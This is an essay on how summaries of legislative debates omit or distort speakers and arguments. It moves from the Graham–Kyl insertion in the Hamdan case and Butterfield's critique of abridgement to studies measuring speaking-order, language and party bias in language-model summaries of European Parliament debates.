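The best-known case of invented debate in the Congressional Record concerns Salim Ahmed Hamdan, a Yemeni whom the US military held at Guantanamo Bay and planned to try before a military commission. Hamdan asked the federal courts to rule the commission unlawful, and in November 2005 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The following month, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which barred courts from hearing such petitions from Guantanamo detainees and replaced them with a limited review. The act expressly applied the new review to pending cases but did not specify whether the bar applied to them, so the Court had to decide whether Hamdan's case could continue.

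Carl Levin, a Democrat and one of the act's three main sponsors, argued that pending cases could go ahead, but the other two, the Republicans Lindsey Graham and Jon Kyl, disagreed. The Record for December 21, 2005, the day the Senate gave its final approval, contains a statement by Levin followed by eight pages of conversation between Graham and Kyl about how the act would end the pending cases.

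The printed conversation between Senators Kyl and Graham never happened. According to SCOTUSblog's *Hamdan and a few minutes in the Senate*, C-SPAN's recording of the proceedings contains no debate, only a few minutes of business and congratulations. Yet the printed exchange reads like live talk. Kyl remarks that Graham is also on the floor, and later that their time is running out. A third senator, Sam Brownback, asks whether he might interrupt.

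According to Slate, senators do this by signing a statement, writing "live" on it, and submitting it with their colleagues' routine consent. The exchange therefore carried no bullet. Graham and Kyl then filed a Supreme Court brief that cited their own conversation and pointed out that readers presume text without a bullet to be live. The Justice Department cited the exchange too, as evidence of what Congress knew when it voted.

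The senators had a real argument, since the exchange expressed what two of the act's sponsors believed, and the Justice Department said that Graham had taken the same position for weeks. Slate replied that Graham's November speeches had not mentioned Hamdan's case, and that an insertion could not have alerted other senators before they voted. Hamdan's lawyers said that the senators had added the text after the act passed, while Slate reported that it went in just before.

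In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a Supreme Court majority allowed the case to continue. Justice John Paul Stevens relied mainly on the text. Congress had applied two paragraphs to pending cases but left out the one that barred petitions. Stevens inferred that the omission was deliberate. Congress had also rejected a draft that would have covered the pending cases. In a footnote that Slate reported, Stevens discounted the Graham–Kyl statements because they appeared to have entered the Record after the debate.

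Levin's own statement of December 21 also had no bullet, and if the recording contains no debate, Levin apparently did not speak it that day. A summarizer who labels the Graham–Kyl exchange as an insertion therefore has to apply the same label to Levin's statement. Levin had made the same argument aloud in earlier debates, and those remarks are better evidence.

The senators kept adding to the record. In 2006, Kyl inserted into the Congressional Record a letter that he and Graham had sent to the attorney general, and he responded to what he called misrepresentations in the press. A later Senate speech cites Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Hamdan* to argue that the 2005 act made no exception for pending cases. A search for what Congress intended in 2005 could also retrieve this speech, even though the speaker already knew how the case had been decided.

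### The judges' quarrel over legislative history

A judge can find a quotation for almost any conclusion in a long debate, which is the point of Judge Leventhal's joke about looking for friends in a crowd. Scalia went further and stopped using legislative history. He argued that Congress votes on a text, that one member's statement does not reveal what the others thought, and that judges who quote floor speeches give members a reason to plant them. In *Hamdan*, he accused the majority of citing the senators who agreed with it and discounting the sponsors who did not. He thought it hardly mattered whether anyone had spoken the words aloud, since senators seldom listen to each other's speeches.

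Defenders reply that when a text is unclear, a judge who ignores the record has to rely on something else, often the judge's own sense of what is reasonable. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in a 1992 article that legislative history can expose a drafting error or explain a technical term. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members who draft statutes. Most of them, from both parties, considered legislative history the most important guide after the text.

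David Law and David Zaring's *Law Versus Ideology* (2010) examined Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2006 and found that both legal factors, such as a statute's complexity, and the justices' ideology helped explain when a justice cited legislative history. This supports a mild version of Leventhal's complaint, but only indirectly, because a justice who cites the record more often does not necessarily quote it more selectively.

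The defenders' argument is stronger for some documents than for others. A rejected draft is hard to fake because it existed before the vote and members had to choose between it and something else, whereas a member gives up almost nothing by making a floor statement. Someone who distrusts the Graham–Kyl exchange can still reasonably rely on the drafts.

A language model asked "Did Congress intend to end the pending Guantanamo cases?" may rely on the Graham–Kyl exchange and miss the omission that persuaded Stevens. A search program will probably rank the exchange near the top because Graham and Kyl were addressing the same question. The omission is much harder to find because no passage states it. To notice it, a model has to compare the paragraphs that the act applied to pending cases with the one it left out.

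The word "Congress" in the question is also misleading, because hundreds of members voted on the act and its own sponsors disagreed about what it meant. A careful answer would be that the text left the issue open, that Levin took one view and Graham and Kyl the other, and that the Supreme Court later ruled for Hamdan. The phrase "Congress intended" would appear only in descriptions of someone's argument or a court's conclusion.

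### Correct the record, flag its gaps, or stay inside it?

A summarizer that uses only the record would write, "Senators Graham and Kyl said that the act would end the pending cases." Anyone can check this sentence against the published document, and it leaves little room for added opinion. It may be enough for a parliamentary clerk who needs a quick guide to a day's transcript, but most readers will assume that the senators said it to their colleagues. Archive assistants make the problem worse when they present such a sentence as an answer without showing how the document was produced.

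A summarizer that corrects the record might leave the exchange out, or add what the record lacks. The detainees had no seats in the Senate, for instance, but their lawyers' briefs explain how they understood the law. Historians routinely use outside sources this way, and a reader who wants to know what happened, rather than what the Record contains, needs them to. But someone must choose which gaps to fill, and that choice can be as partisan as the original omission. A model may also fill a gap with a plausible argument that nobody made.

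Flagging adds a few words, as in "In a written exchange that they did not deliver on the floor, Senators Graham and Kyl said that the act would end the pending cases." The reader keeps the evidence and learns how much weight to give it. But flags take up space, and readers will stop noticing them if every sentence has one. The summarizer must also know when a flag is needed. In this case, nothing in the Record showed that the exchange was not delivered on the floor, and the proof came from a television recording and from Senate officials.

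How a summarizer should handle a gap in the record depends on where the gap arose. If a search program missed a speech that is in the archive, the summarizer should correct the omission, because the mistake is its own. If the archive lacks a whole class of documents, such as subcommittee debates, one standing note about what the tool can search is more useful than a warning in every summary. When the summarizer uses inserted text or a majority-written report, it should flag this in the same sentence, with the same wording for every party. An argument that nobody was in a position to make in the chamber belongs in a separate, sourced paragraph, so that readers don't mistake it for part of the debate.

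## Omission: whose speeches a summary leaves out

A complete record is too long for most readers, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. The British historian E. H. Carr, in *What is History?* (1961), argued that all historical writing depends on such decisions, because the historian chooses "to which facts to give the floor", and in what order. For example, historians care about Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, a small river in Italy, but not about the millions of other people who have crossed it.

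Carr's best example is Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister, who left 300 boxes of papers when he died in 1929. His secretary, Bernhardt, published a selection in three volumes of about 600 pages each. It emphasized Stresemann's successes with the Western powers and gave less room to his dealings with the Soviet Union, which had taken up much of his time but seemed to have achieved nothing. In 1935 an English translator cut perhaps another third, and the Soviet Union almost disappeared. Both men had sensible reasons for their choices, and neither had to falsify anything. Carr adds that if the originals and Bernhardt's volumes had been lost, nobody would have questioned the English version.

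Bernhardt's preference is easy to understand, since he wanted to honor his employer. But a language model can leave people out in patterns that no editor would choose, such as skipping those who spoke halfway through a debate. To find these patterns, researchers need to define omission in a way that lets them count it.

### Inclusion bias and hallucination bias

Steen and Markert (2023) gave two definitions in *Bias in News Summarization*. They studied how news summaries treat men and women, but the definitions apply to any groups, including parties.

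A summarizer has inclusion bias if a person's group affects the chance that the summary mentions them. Let *e* be a person, *D* the document, *S* the summary and *g*(*e*) the person's group. A summarizer without inclusion bias satisfies

*p*(*e* ∈ *S* | *e* ∈ *D*, *g*(*e*) = A) = *p*(*e* ∈ *S* | *e* ∈ *D*, *g*(*e*) = B).

Steen and Markert measure departures from this by dividing the larger odds of being mentioned by the smaller and subtracting 1, so equal treatment scores zero. For example, if a summarizer mentions 80 percent of party A's speakers and 60 percent of party B's, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and the score is 4/1.5 − 1, or about 1.67.

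A summarizer has hallucination bias if it adds people who are not in the document and those people belong to one group more often than another. A checker can find these additions by tracing each person in the summary back to the transcript, whereas finding omissions requires starting from the transcript and looking for each speaker in the summary.

Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles by assigning male and female names at random. The seven models they tested showed almost no inclusion bias, with scores between 0.00 and 0.04. But when the models inserted people who were not in the article, between 81 and 94 percent of those whose gender could be identified were men. The models often added famous names from the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev.

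Models may not be as fair when choosing among politicians. News articles are short and usually put the main point first, which makes it easy to select what to include. Steen and Markert warn that biases may appear where selection is more complicated, and it is much more complicated in a debate with 25 speakers.

### Rebuilding each speech from the summary

Cunningham and colleagues adapted both definitions to debates. A summary can name a member but leave out what the member said, so they measured how much of each speech the summary included rather than whether the member's name appeared.

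The data are 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers in 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models wrote the summaries: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarized each debate by four methods, using each method once on the English translation and once on the original mixture of languages, for a total of 2,000 summaries. The newest model dates from October 2025, so the results may not hold for models in use now.

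The researchers gave another model, Alibaba's Qwen3, a finished summary and the name of one speaker. Qwen3 did not see the debate. It wrote down whatever the summary attributed to that speaker: the issue, the position, the arguments and the proposals. A program then used BERTScore, the measure of similarity in meaning, to compare this reconstruction with the original speech. If *D* is the summary, *i* the original speech and *ŝ* the reconstruction, then

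*ŝ* = *f*<sub>REC</sub>(*D*, speaker), and the speaker's score is BERTScore(*i*, *ŝ*).

A speaker scores zero if the summary leaves them out or reports their speech without their name, because Qwen3 then has nothing to write. Qwen3 wrote none of the summaries, so it was not grading its own work.

The doughnut debate between John, Paul and Ringo illustrates the difference this makes.

| Summary of the debate | BERTScore of the whole summary | Average BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
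|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Leaving out Ringo lowers the score on the ordinary measure by only 0.08, because his two colleagues used much of the same vocabulary. When each speaker is scored separately and the scores are averaged, the omission lowers the result by a third, to about 0.51, because Ringo's score is zero while the other two reconstructions are good. Swapping John and Paul lowers the average just as much, because each reconstruction then contradicts the speech it is compared with.

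The new measure scores the fair paraphrase only 0.05 or 0.06 above the two faulty summaries and well below the faithful summary, so it penalizes a summarizer for using its own words. A small gap between two models may mean only that one paraphrases more freely. Comparing groups of speakers within one model's summaries is safer, because the model's wording habits affect every group.

Cunningham and colleagues use the two parts of BERTScore, recall and precision, to separate inclusion bias from hallucination bias. Recall falls when a summary leaves material out, so a gap in recall between groups indicates inclusion bias. Precision falls when a summary adds material, so a gap in precision indicates hallucination bias.

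These results depend on Qwen3 reading the summaries correctly. Three human experts checked its reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them correct, with pairs of experts agreeing 93 percent of the time. On a separate sample of 147 speeches, the researchers replaced Qwen3 with three other models, and the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher. The human check is small, but it makes it unlikely that Qwen3's mistakes produced the main results. It does not test whether BERTScore rates the reconstructions fairly, which matters most for speeches in other languages.

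### Speakers in the middle

To see how speaking order affects coverage, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve for each model. If *x* is a speaker's place in the debate, from near 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last, and *μ* is the expected score, the curve for summaries written in a single step is

logit(*μ*) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*².

The logit function keeps *μ* between 0 and 1, and the squared term lets the curve dip in the middle. Further terms adjust the curve for each of the other methods. Putting the published coefficients into the formula gives the expected scores below. The staged method here is the longer variant, which condenses the forms for individual speeches into four digests.

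| Model | Single step: first speaker | Single step: middle | Single step: last | Staged: first speaker | Staged: middle | Staged: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

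When Claude Sonnet 4 summarized a debate in a single step, the first speaker's score was on average more than twice that of a speaker in the middle. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 came closest to treating all speakers equally.

Some of this dip could be legitimate. European Parliament debates often open with the rapporteur, the member responsible for the report under discussion, and close with replies, so members in the middle may have less to add. But all five models summarized the same debates, and some covered the beginning more while others covered the end more. If the content of the speeches were the only cause, GPT-5 should have omitted about as much of the middle as Claude did.

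### Asking for equal attention, and working in stages

Cunningham and colleagues added an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers", but it had no significant effect on any model's speaking-order bias. With GPT-5, it lowered every speaker's expected score, from 0.50 to 0.32 for the first speaker and from 0.42 to 0.28 for one in the middle. The study does not establish why the instruction failed, but a likely reason is that the model still has to extract 25 speeches from one long text in a single attempt.

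With staging, the model fills in the form for each speech separately, so no speech sits in the middle of a longer text, and the final step works from much less text. The form's headings come from political science research on bargaining, which may be why staging worked here even though other researchers had found that it often harmed summaries of texts without a fixed structure.

The longer variant made coverage more even across speakers for all five models, but partly by reducing coverage of the speakers who had the most. With Claude Sonnet 4, coverage rose by 0.09 for the middle speaker and fell by 0.08 for the first. This may suit readers who care about equal treatment but not those who want the rapporteur's case in full.

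The shorter variant, without the digests, was less effective. It helped GPT-5, which had little speaking-order bias to correct, but did not significantly change that bias in the Claude models. It made the two small models favor the end of the debate even more. With Phi-4, the last speaker's expected score rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08. The model probably receives the forms in speaking order, so the last step can reproduce the same bias with shorter texts.

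Material can also still drop out between stages, as the Soviet Union did between Stresemann's boxes, Bernhardt's volumes and the English translation.

### Speakers of smaller languages

Cunningham and colleagues grouped the Parliament's languages into four levels by number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had seen in training. Speeches in languages with fewer articles scored lower, although speaking order mattered more than language. The penalty was clearest in the Claude models. The researchers detected no penalty in Phi-4 or Gemma 3 for mid-debate speakers, who already scored close to zero in every language. Staging had no clear benefit except some improvement with Claude Haiku 4.5 for languages with a medium number of articles.

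The researchers expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it remained. The models' command of Latvian or Estonian is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. The researchers suggest that the official translations had already lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translated through a third language.

The measurement itself could also explain the language penalty. The program compared each English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual model that handles smaller languages less well. An Estonian speech could therefore score badly even if the summary reported it perfectly. Comparing the reconstructions with the official English translations as well would help to separate measurement error from unfair summaries. Until somebody does that, the language penalty is weaker evidence of unfairness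 than the neglect of mid-debate speakers.

### Fuller coverage for left-of-center groups

To compare parties, Cunningham and colleagues again controlled for speaking order and estimated the score of a mid-debate speaker from each political group. Both Claude models represented members of left-of-center groups more fully than other members, and so did Phi-4 when it worked in stages.

The gap was mainly in recall. The summaries included more of what left-of-center members had said, but they did not seem to misstate other groups' views more often. A fact-checker who read only the summaries would not notice these omissions.

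However, the method makes misstatement harder to see. When a summary leaves a speaker out, the researchers give the empty reconstruction a perfect precision score because it contains nothing false. Suppose a summary mentions all ten speakers from one group, with a precision of 0.8, but only five of the ten from another, with a precision of 0.6. The five missing speakers each count as 1, so both groups average 0.8, even though the summary distorted the second group's views more when it included them. The evidence for omission is therefore stronger than the evidence against misstatement. A fairer comparison of precision would include only the speakers the summary mentions.

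Phi-4's party gap appeared only after staging had reduced the speaking-order problem. When a model ignores most people who speak in the middle of a debate, members of every party score close to zero, so the scores can't differ much by party. Once the model covers more speakers, it can cover one party's better. The researchers conclude that the single-step method had hidden the bias. That is plausible, but staging might also have created some of it, for example if the model fills in the forms more thoroughly for some parties. Comparing the completed forms with the speeches, before the model combines them, would show where the gap begins.

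### What else could explain the party gap?

The party comparison, as described, controls for speaking order but not for several other ways the parties' speeches may differ, so a party gap in the summaries does not yet prove that a model prefers one party's politics.

Speech length is the simplest reason recall could differ between groups even if the model treated everyone alike. If a model gives each speaker 40 words, it can cover most of a one-minute speech but only a small part of a five-minute one. A group whose members made longer speeches would then have lower recall.

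A speaker's role could also matter, since a rapporteur or group spokesperson usually gets more coverage than an ordinary member, and often should. These people tend to speak early, so adjusting for speaking order removes some, but not all, of this difference. Language could also produce a party gap if the groups that fared worse had more members who spoke smaller languages. The party estimates do not rule this out, because the researchers examined language in a separate analysis.

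Topic is the most misleading of these explanations, as Steen and Markert showed with deliberately crude summarizers. One picked sentences at random from news articles and looked biased toward men because the articles mentioned men more often. Adjusting for the number of mentions removed this apparent bias. But even after the adjustment, a summarizer that wrote more about sports stories than family stories had a bias score of 0.14, higher than the 0.10 of one they had designed to be sexist. In a parliament, a model that summarized environmental debates more fully than budget debates would seem to favor whichever parties talk more about the environment. Comparing speakers only with others in the same debate would remove most of this effect.

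Another possibility is that models handle some parties' language better than others'. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had five models translate 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. For each of the 420 language pairs, they ranked eight political groupings by translation quality, from 0 points for the worst to 7 for the best. If a model translated all the groupings equally well, each would average 3.5.

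In a later paper, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026), they measured how well models predict each group's sentences. Their measure, perplexity, is

PPL(*t*) = 2<sup>−(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*)</sup>,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability that the model assigns to a text of *L* tokens (words or parts of words). A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The results for Meta's Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion parameters, are typical.

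| Political grouping, roughly from left to right | Translation points (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is more predictable) |
|---|---|---|
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 0.34 | 22.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.47 | 20.4 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 1.06 | 24.4 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 5.16 | 23.8 |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 5.81 | 20.4 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 4.32 | 24.9 |
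| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic) | 3.44 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group | 2.40 | 25.2 |

The two largest groups, one on each side, do best on both measures, while the Greens and the radical left get poor translations. The scores in neither column rise or fall steadily from left to right. Group size does not fully explain the differences either, since the model predicts the small Eurosceptic group almost as well as the two largest.

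Topic alone does not explain the translation gap. Lerner and Yvon used parliamentary committees as a stand-in for topic, and political group still made a statistically significant difference in at least 405 of the 420 language pairs on their more sensitive quality score. But with so many sentences, even a small gap is statistically significant, and ranks don't show how large it is. On their other quality score, which runs to 100, the best- and worst-served groups were less than two points apart in translations into English.

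Perplexity follows a somewhat different pattern in national politics. Across party manifestos in ten languages, Lerner and Yvon found that models usually predicted social democratic parties best and nationalist and radical right parties worst. They first matched the parties' texts by length, because the models predicted longer texts better. The differences between parties hardly changed when developers turned a raw model into a chatbot, which suggests that they come from the original training text rather than from later instructions about politics.

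Predictability might affect summaries, because a model that assigns a low probability to a party's usual phrases is less likely to write them. But an unusual speech might instead stand out and get more attention. Neither paper tested summaries. The Parliament figures also fit the summary results badly, since the center-right should have done as well as the center-left if predictability were the main cause. Predictability could still help explain the poor coverage of nationalist parties.

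Older research found a tilt in the same direction as the one in the debate summaries. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, had early models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2 summarize sets of 20 political tweets, and used a classifier to label each summary sentence as left or right. They counted a summary as fair if it matched the mixture in the tweets, which is only one possible baseline. The models came fairly close when the tweets were balanced or mostly left-leaning. When three-quarters of the tweets leaned right, the left's share of the summary was 20 to 35 percentage points too high. Splitting the space evenly doesn't explain this, because it would have produced an equally large error in the other direction when most tweets leaned left. Further training on tweet summaries usually increased the tilt. These models are now obsolete,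 and tweets are not speeches, but the result makes it less likely that the party gap is peculiar to the European Parliament.

The party gap therefore deserves serious attention, but it is too early to estimate how much of it comes from a model's political preferences. The next step is to repeat the analysis, controlling for speech length, role and language and making comparisons only within the same debate.

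### Which omissions are fair

The reconstruction method gives speakers a score of zero if a summary leaves them out, whether they just thanked the rapporteur or made the only case against the bill. Its ideal summary would therefore include everyone, however little they said.

The United Nations employs précis-writers to produce official summary records of some of its meetings. According to the United Nations' *Précis-writing*, these records should indicate who spoke, what they said and what the meeting decided. The writers routinely leave out courtesies, digressions and widely known facts, as described in UN Geneva's *What is précis-writing?* They also use their judgment about what to condense, expand or explain.

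A legislative summary can safely omit courtesies, digressions, and most procedural remarks. Omitting widely known facts takes more care, because opponents often disagree about which facts those are. A summary can also omit repetition if it keeps the number of people who made the point. "Five members of party B made the same objection" is much shorter than five speeches and loses little. It is harder to justify omitting a party's only speaker, the only argument on one side, or a concession by a member who then voted the other way. Keeping an argument but omitting the reply to it does a different kind of damage, because it changes the meaning of what remains.

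A summary can also include a short note, such as "Eighteen other members spoke," so that readers know it is selective. The summarizer should apply the same rules for omission to every party. An auditor can check this by listing the omitted speakers and the reason for leaving out each one. If most of the speeches omitted as "digressions" came from the opposition, the rule is probably flawed.

The UN also gives speakers a way to object. According to UN Geneva's *Preparation of Summary Records*, a delegation has a week to request a correction, which staff check against the sound recording. A correction cannot add anything the speaker did not say, but a representative who is still dissatisfied can have the full speech circulated. A parliament that publishes machine-written summaries could offer its members the same right and link each summary to the speeches it left out.

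## Abridgement: how opposing arguments drop out of a shorter account

A summary can name every speaker in a debate and still leave out most of their objections, so a proposal that half the chamber disliked may look popular. Historians have worried about this risk of abridgement since at least 1931, when the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield argued that histories favor the winning side more as they get shorter.

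### Butterfield's argument

The Whigs and the Tories were the two main parties in British politics from the late seventeenth century to the mid-nineteenth. The Whigs stood for Parliament, liberty and a Protestant monarchy. Historians such as Thomas Babington Macaulay told English history as a story in which Whigs and Protestants advanced liberty while Tories and Catholics obstructed it. Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, objected to this story, but he used lowercase "whig" for any history that divides people of the past into friends and enemies of progress.

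Political loyalty explained only part of the habit, in his view. The rest came from abridgement. His argument runs through several chapters, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Historical change comes from conflict between parties, and often neither side wanted the result.
2. Nobody can tell the whole of that conflict, so every historian abridges.
3. An abridger needs a rule for what to leave out, and the handiest rule is to keep what matters to people today.
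4. The side whose ideas resemble today's passes that test more easily. The other side drops out, or stays in as an obstacle.
5. The remaining story looks simpler and more certain than the events were, because the omitted parts were the complications.

History therefore becomes "more whig in proportion as it becomes more abridged", a line William Cronon quoted in a 2012 column for the American Historical Association.

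Butterfield's main example is religious liberty. Sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics both persecuted people, and he thought modern liberty was better understood as a result of the clash between them. A short history reduces this to "the Reformation led to liberty". Butterfield allows that there may be truth in this, but a reader who starts from it will probably conclude that Protestants were fighting for modern liberty, which Butterfield thought Martin Luther would have deplored.

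Butterfield's argument shows only that shortening an account favors the winners when the person doing it has the outcome in mind, which is a weaker claim than the slogan about abridgement. The argument depends mostly on its third step, which he presents as a temptation rather than a necessity. An abridger could instead keep what mattered to people at the time. Butterfield even denies that whig history is a genuine abridgement, because it relies on a hidden rule of selection.

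A writer describing the invented chamber's bill after it passes 60 to 40 will probably want to explain why it passed. Party A's reasons are directly relevant, and party B's objections seem irrelevant. But if those objections forced an exemption that won over the last few supporters, the writer needs to include them to explain the law that passed.

### What later historians objected to

E. H. Carr joked that Butterfield had attacked Whig historians for 130 pages without naming a single one. The lack of examples is a real weakness, because Butterfield never compares a long history with a shorter version of it and so describes a plausible mechanism without measuring it.

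According to Jardine's *Whigs and Stories* (2003), early reviewers complained that Tory and Catholic historians had the same failings. This weakens the fourth step. If a Tory's short history leaves out the Whigs, shortening may exaggerate the author's existing bias rather than make every account favor the winners.

Stefan Collini, reviewing a biography of Butterfield for the London Review of Books in 2005, found it unclear whether *The Whig Interpretation of History* condemns only triumphant stories or all large-scale history. If all large-scale history is at fault, the only remedy is to stop summarizing. Cronon accepts that some whiggishness is inescapable but thinks historians can limit it, for instance by explaining the losers on their own terms and showing where events might have gone differently.

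Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling 'das Herbert Butterfieldproblem'*, argues that most readers have misunderstood Butterfield's target. In Haughton's reading, Butterfield believed in progress but denied that any one party had produced it, and he wanted Catholics and Tories to get credit for their part. By the same reasoning, a losing side's arguments may have shaped the result, which is a better reason than politeness for a summarizer to include them.

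Butterfield's own remedy is to cut the details while preserving the relations between events. This is good advice, but it assumes that the abridger already knows those relations, and historians often disagree about them. His more practical suggestion is to look for general statements that hint at the complexity beneath them. For example, "Parliament passed the bill after opponents won an exemption for small firms" is only a little longer than "Parliament passed the bill", but from it the reader learns that the bill was contested.

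### Scoring a provision by its arguments

In a 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues compared a debate with shorter versions of it, which Butterfield had not done. For each version, they built a network of supporting and attacking arguments and calculated how strong each provision looked.

Every provision starts at 0.5, halfway between rejection and acceptance, and every argument from a speech starts at 0.2. The rule first combines the supporters. If their strengths are *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the combined support is

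*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)…

The combined attack, *A*, follows the same formula. The provision's strength is then

0.5 + 0.5(*S* − *A*).

A score above 0.5 means net support, and a score below it means net opposition.

Suppose one argument supports a provision and two attack it. The support is 0.2. The attack is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is less than 0.4 because each further argument on a side adds less than the one before. The provision's strength is 0.5 + 0.5(0.2 − 0.36) = 0.42.

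| Arguments in the summary | Combined support | Combined attack | Strength of the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter, two attackers | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| One supporter, one attacker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One supporter, no attackers | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Leaving out both attackers turns net opposition into net support, although everything that remains in the summary is true.

Arguments also change each other's strength. If someone rebuts one of the two attacking arguments with an argument of strength 0.2, the attacking argument's strength falls to 0.16 and the provision's recovers to 0.44. A summary that keeps the attack but drops the rebuttal makes the provision look weaker than it did in the debate.

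### Two debates, two models

Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku each summarized two European Parliament debates in response to a prompt that asked for a comprehensive summary. Cunningham and colleagues then scored the summaries with conventional measures and measures of their own.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
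| Entailment check | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Average share of arguments in favor of a provision (0.53 in debate 1 itself, 0.50 in debate 2) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Provisions that kept their balance of support or opposition | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Provisions within 0.1 of their original strength | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

The percentages match counts out of 27 provisions in the first debate and 15 in the second. The worst summary therefore kept the balance for about 5 of the 27 provisions, and the best for about 8 of the 15.

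BERTScore shows almost none of this. It gave both summaries of the second debate 0.84, although Sonnet kept 40 percent of the provisions near their original strength and Haiku kept none. The entailment check scored Haiku's summary of the first debate higher, even though that summary did worse on balance. ROUGE-2 gave the models different scores, but mainly because Sonnet reused more of the original wording.

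The researchers learned little from two other measures. The first was whether arguments connected to a provision, and nearly all of those in the summaries did. The second was whether a provision belonged to a set of arguments that do not conflict with each other and can answer every attack on the set. No provision did, in the debates or the summaries, so every summary got a perfect score.

Cunningham and colleagues published scores for seven provisions from the second debate, and both models' summaries made all seven look stronger. Four of them scored 0.50 in the debate and 0.90 in Haiku's summary.

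### The Better Regulation provision

One of the seven provisions was a request that the European Commission and member states continue the Better Regulation programme and report on its progress. It scored 0.47 in the debate, which means slight opposition, compared with 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's.

The arguments behind these scores help explain the difference. The network for Haiku's summary contained three direct supporters and one attacker, a sentence reporting that Kyriacos Triantaphyllides, a left-wing member from Cyprus, thought the report might worsen inequality by helping large companies. Sonnet's had five supporters and six attackers. Several came from Triantaphyllides, and others from Godfrey Bloom of the UK Independence Party, who dismissed state aid as wasteful, and Andreas Mölzer of Austria's Freedom Party, who linked public fear of globalization to the European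 Union's eastward enlargement.

One of Haiku's three supporters was a sentence that began "The consensus seemed to be" and said that Europe must invest in education and research and create flexible market conditions. A sentence like this attributes some members' view to the whole chamber, which can hide more disagreement than omitting any single speech.

But none of the seven attacks on the provision mentions regulation. Triantaphyllides objected to the whole report, and Bloom's complaint about state aid would fit almost any economic debate. The supporters are not much more specific. One of Haiku's says that isolation is not an option and that the EU must ensure growth. The score may therefore measure the tone of the surrounding discussion more than opinions about the provision.

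The count also depends on how a summary divides an argument into sentences. Sonnet spread Triantaphyllides's case over several sentences, and each counted as a separate attacker. Haiku compressed it into one, so the network had fewer attackers even though the summary kept the objection.

### How much of the shift is real?

Part of the shift may come from mislabeled links between arguments. Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Haiku to label the links because it was cheaper than Sonnet, and its labels were right 68 percent of the time. Some of its errors were probably cases that people would dispute too, since agreement between the human coders was conventionally fair to moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.30 to 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But a debate with 198 arguments contains 19,503 pairs, so even a much lower error rate would put many false links into the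 network.

The formula causes a different problem when both sides have many arguments, because *S* and *A* both approach 1 and the score approaches 0.5 whatever the proportions. With 20 direct supporters and 10 attackers, a provision scores only 0.55. A summary that keeps 2 supporters and 1 attacker preserves the proportions but raises the score to 0.58. A debate score near 0.5 therefore does not prove that the chamber was evenly divided, since a two-to-one majority of arguments can produce it.

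This bunching can explain small shifts. If supporters outnumber attackers by two to one, proportional shortening can raise a score from just above 0.5 to at most about 0.62, which would exceed the 0.1 limit in some cases. Bunching cannot turn net opposition into net support, because the larger side stays larger. By direct counting, it therefore does not explain why the Better Regulation provision rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

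Counting only direct support and attack, three supporters and one attacker, worth 0.2 each, give 0.64, so the other 0.25 of the 0.89 score must come from arguments that strengthened or weakened each other. For Sonnet's summary, five supporters and six attackers give 0.47, which equals the debate's score, so links between arguments account for the whole rise to 0.54.

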